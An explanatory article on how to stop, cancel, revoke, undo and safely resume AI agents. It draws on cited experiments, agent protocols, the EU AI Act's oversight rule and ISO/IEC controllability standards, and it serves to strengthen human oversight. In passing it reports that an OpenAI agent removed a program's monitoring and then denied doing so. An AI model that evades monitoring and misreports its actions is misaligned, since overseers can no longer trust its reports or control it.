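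Approval prompts also failed in all five frameworks that offer them, because another action from the same step could go ahead while the user was deciding. For example, if a refund needs approval but the email confirming it doesn't, the customer could get the email before the user rejects the refund. The problem occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so it is probably much rarer in everyday use.

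Khan's solution is a separate program, or gate, that every action must pass through. It blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each change, but it only works if no action can bypass it. A cautious model is no substitute for the gate. In 20 of 100 runs of one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the details of a cancellation but didn't carry it out. Khan calls this caution "a disposition, not an enforced guarantee".

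Long-running tools need to check for stop commands themselves. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A tool that regularly checked in with Temporal stopped when the user cancelled, but one that did the same work without checking in completed its action.

### What about work on other computers?

A gate on the user's computer can't stop work that another company's server has already accepted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. For long-running work, MCP's *Tasks* requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation, but the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". This is reasonable because some work can't be stopped halfway, but it means an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

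Helper agents make it harder to stop a system. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls in agent software, notes that A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel them all. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue after a cancellation.

Suppose 20 helpers are each deleting five files a second, and the user cancels one helper every three seconds. The last helper stops after a minute, by which time they have deleted another 3,150 files. A single command that stopped them all in 0.2 seconds would limit this to 20 files.

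Revoking an agent's access can help when a stop command fails, but it may not stop everything the agent has started. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a user who cancels a task, receives confirmation, revokes the agent's digital key and sees the process exit. A job the agent had already queued can still run, because another computer has accepted it.

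In a small set of scripted tests, Zhu and Wang found that this kind of late action still went through in all three runs that relied on cancelling the task or withdrawing the authority centrally. It was blocked in all four runs where the service itself refused anything that depended on the old authority.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which covers legal controls on agents, proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This is a sensible default, but if two users share a sub-agent, shutting it down for one would interrupt the other's work. Zhu and Wang would let the sub-agent continue only if the second user's permission is enough by itself.

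One system can report that the old authority has ended, that something is still active, or that the status is unknown. Stop buttons should report the same three states. If a server hasn't replied, "unknown" is a much more useful message than "stopped".

### How much does each safeguard save?

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong folder at five files a second, and the user presses stop after four seconds. The number of deleted files is:

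5 × (reaction time + stopping time)

Suppose an agent is deleting five files per second, and a person presses stop after four seconds. If the agent stops itself ten seconds after the press, it deletes 5 × 14 = 70 files. If the software blocks it within 0.2 seconds of the press, it deletes at most 5 × 4.2 = 21 files, which saves 49.

A fast stop would save the same 49 files even if the user were slower to notice, because it only reduces losses after the user presses it. Someone who took a minute to notice would lose 350 files with the slow stop and 301 with the fast one.

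A trash folder helps with both delays. The software moves each file there instead of erasing it, so the user can recover all 21 files, or all 301. The agent must not be able to empty the folder, and the folder needs enough space to hold the files.

The designer could also require confirmation before any bulk deletion. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 14% of dangerous commands. If this user does no better, the confirmation prompt would reduce the average loss by only about 14%.

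| Safeguards | Files deleted, on average | Files permanently lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop obeyed after 10 seconds | 70 | 70 |
| Stop obeyed after 10 seconds, with confirmation | 60 | 60 |
| Stop obeyed after 0.2 seconds | 21 | 21 |
| Stop obeyed after 0.2 seconds, with confirmation | 18 | 18 |
| Stop obeyed after 0.2 seconds, with a trash folder | 21 | 0 |
| All three safeguards | 18 | 0 |

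The confirmation also takes time. If one bulk deletion in 200 is a mistake and the user catches 14% of those mistakes, it takes about 1,430 prompts to catch one. At five seconds per prompt, the user spends about two hours to prevent one mistaken deletion, when they could have restored the files from the trash folder.

It makes more sense for an agent to ask for confirmation before emptying the trash than before moving files there. Emptying the trash is permanent and happens less often, so the user may also read the prompt more carefully. If there is no trash folder, the agent should ask before deleting files. If it has to ask only above a certain number of files, that number should be counted across commands, because otherwise the agent could delete them one at a time without ever asking.

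### Which actions can an agent undo?

A user can recover a file from a trash folder because the file still exists. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for an exact undo in *Can You Undo It?*. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user or agent must already have permission to restore it, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by anyone outside. It may therefore be impossible to exactly undo the deletion of a public post, even if its author has a copy of everything.

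Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter.

Even a successful undo can erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased any changes a colleague had made since the agent's edit. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. An undo command should check for later changes before it overwrites anything.

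Undo should cover the agent's memory too. If the user restores deleted files but the agent still has a record of deleting them, its next steps may make no sense. If the software also erases that record, the agent may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the memory and the files together but keeps information from the failed attempt.

Another approach is to delay the effects of an agent's actions. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent edits and deletes files in a temporary copy, while outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before it applies the changes and sends the messages. It blocked the harmful result in all 45 risky tasks, whereas an ordinary agent went ahead every time. Reversing the temporary changes typically took about four milliseconds.

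Holding an agent's emails in an outbox until its task is finished gives the user time to stop them, which a trash folder can't do. This doesn't work for tasks where the agent needs a reply to its first email before it can finish.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. Asking before every change would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their own rule, which also treated a web request as a possible data leak once the agent had read data, would have produced 1,904. Asking only about the most severe actions would have produced 1,087. In a separate set of attacks, however, that approach would have produced prompts for only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while asking before every change would have covered 18 and their own rule all 29. To reduce prompts safely, designers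 have to make more actions reversible.

### What do the law and standards require?

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as amended up to July 2026. The rule requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

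According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in already regulated products, listed in Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment, so the rules could cover an agent that screens job applicants, though they normally wouldn't cover one that tidies a developer's files.

Article 14 leaves most of the choices in this section open. It sets no maximum stopping time, so the agent that deletes 70 files and the one that deletes 21 might both comply. It also does not define a safe state, mention helper agents or specify who may restart a stopped system.

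Technical standards could fill these gaps. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), points to a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). But according to the European Parliament, only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), treats a system as controllable if it can show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the controls and another takes them over. The transfer can include a confirmation.

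ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it classes uncertain states as unsafe. So if an agent has stopped but nobody knows whether its last payment went through, it is not yet in a safe state. Whether the agent reaches a safe state is a good test of a stop button, and a stricter one than whether the agent has stopped in the everyday sense.

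The introduction to TS 8200 says that control should ideally transfer within "reasonable" limits of time, but gives no number. A single limit is unlikely to suit both a factory robot and an agent that writes reports. Developers could instead publish how long each product takes to block new actions and how long its longest uninterruptible operation lasts. Buyers and laboratories could then test both figures, much as they can test a car against 50 N. The 0.2 seconds in the example should be achievable on one computer, since Khan's gate added so little delay, but nobody can guarantee it for a server that may ignore a cancellation.

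### When may a stopped agent carry on?

An agent should stay paused until a person restarts it, even if that means waiting all night. The settings below are proposals, and some have much better support than others.

| Question | Proposed setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who may resume? | The person who stopped it or a named owner, but never the agent or its helpers | Analogy with machines |
| What should happen first? | The software checks which actions took effect | Experiments |
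| Where should the summary come from? | The log of actions, not the model's own account | A few incidents |
| Do earlier permissions survive? | Yes after a pause, but not after a cancellation or revocation | Analogy and existing practice |
| Do earlier restrictions survive? | Yes, always | One well-documented incident |

As in the example of the conveyor and the trapped sleeve, if a security engineer stops an agent because it is sending out customer data, the developer who started it shouldn't be able to resume it without talking to the engineer. If the user was working alone, one press is enough to resume the agent. Sending a new instruction can also count as permission to resume, unless the user asked to see the plan first.

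Before resuming, the software has to find out what happened to any action that was under way. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose connection failed after a remote service made a change but before it confirmed the change. Simply retrying duplicated the change in 53% of runs, which could mean charging a customer twice.

Giving each request a unique key lets the service detect a repeat. In a subscription renewal task, this raised the rate of successful recovery from 40% to 100%, but it didn't help when the service ignored the keys. In those cases, the agent should check with the service whether the first request went through before trying again, or leave the question to a person. Sah and colleagues simulated network faults, mostly with small models, but a user who presses stop while a request is pending creates the same uncertainty about whether it went through.

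The summary should list what finished, what didn't and what is still unknown. In the deletion example, it might show that the agent moved 21 files to the trash, sent one email and requested a payment that the bank hasn't confirmed. It might also show that one of the agent's three helpers hasn't responded. The summary should come from the action log because a model's account can be false, as when an OpenAI agent denied removing a program's monitoring.

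A pause should preserve standing permissions. Otherwise the user would face a new round of prompts each time a stray key press paused the agent, and might approve them all without reading. Cancelling a task should end the permissions given for it, because someone who cancels after the agent misbehaves may not realise that a broad permission, such as one to run any Python program, is still active. An approval for one action should expire even after a pause if the relevant files or prices have changed.

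After a revocation, the agent should need new credentials. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox, already issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when a sandbox restarts. This prevents a leftover process from acting with the old credentials. The user still decides how much the new ones should allow.

Restrictions on an agent should survive summaries and restarts. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw apparently disappeared from a summary. If the software around the model stores "don't delete anything until I approve" as a rule and checks each action against it, neither a summary nor a restart can remove it.

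An accidental pause can still waste a night's work if nobody notices it. The software could send the user a message after a few minutes, with the summary and a button to resume. The agent shouldn't resume just because the user hasn't answered, since they may have stopped it on purpose and gone to get help.
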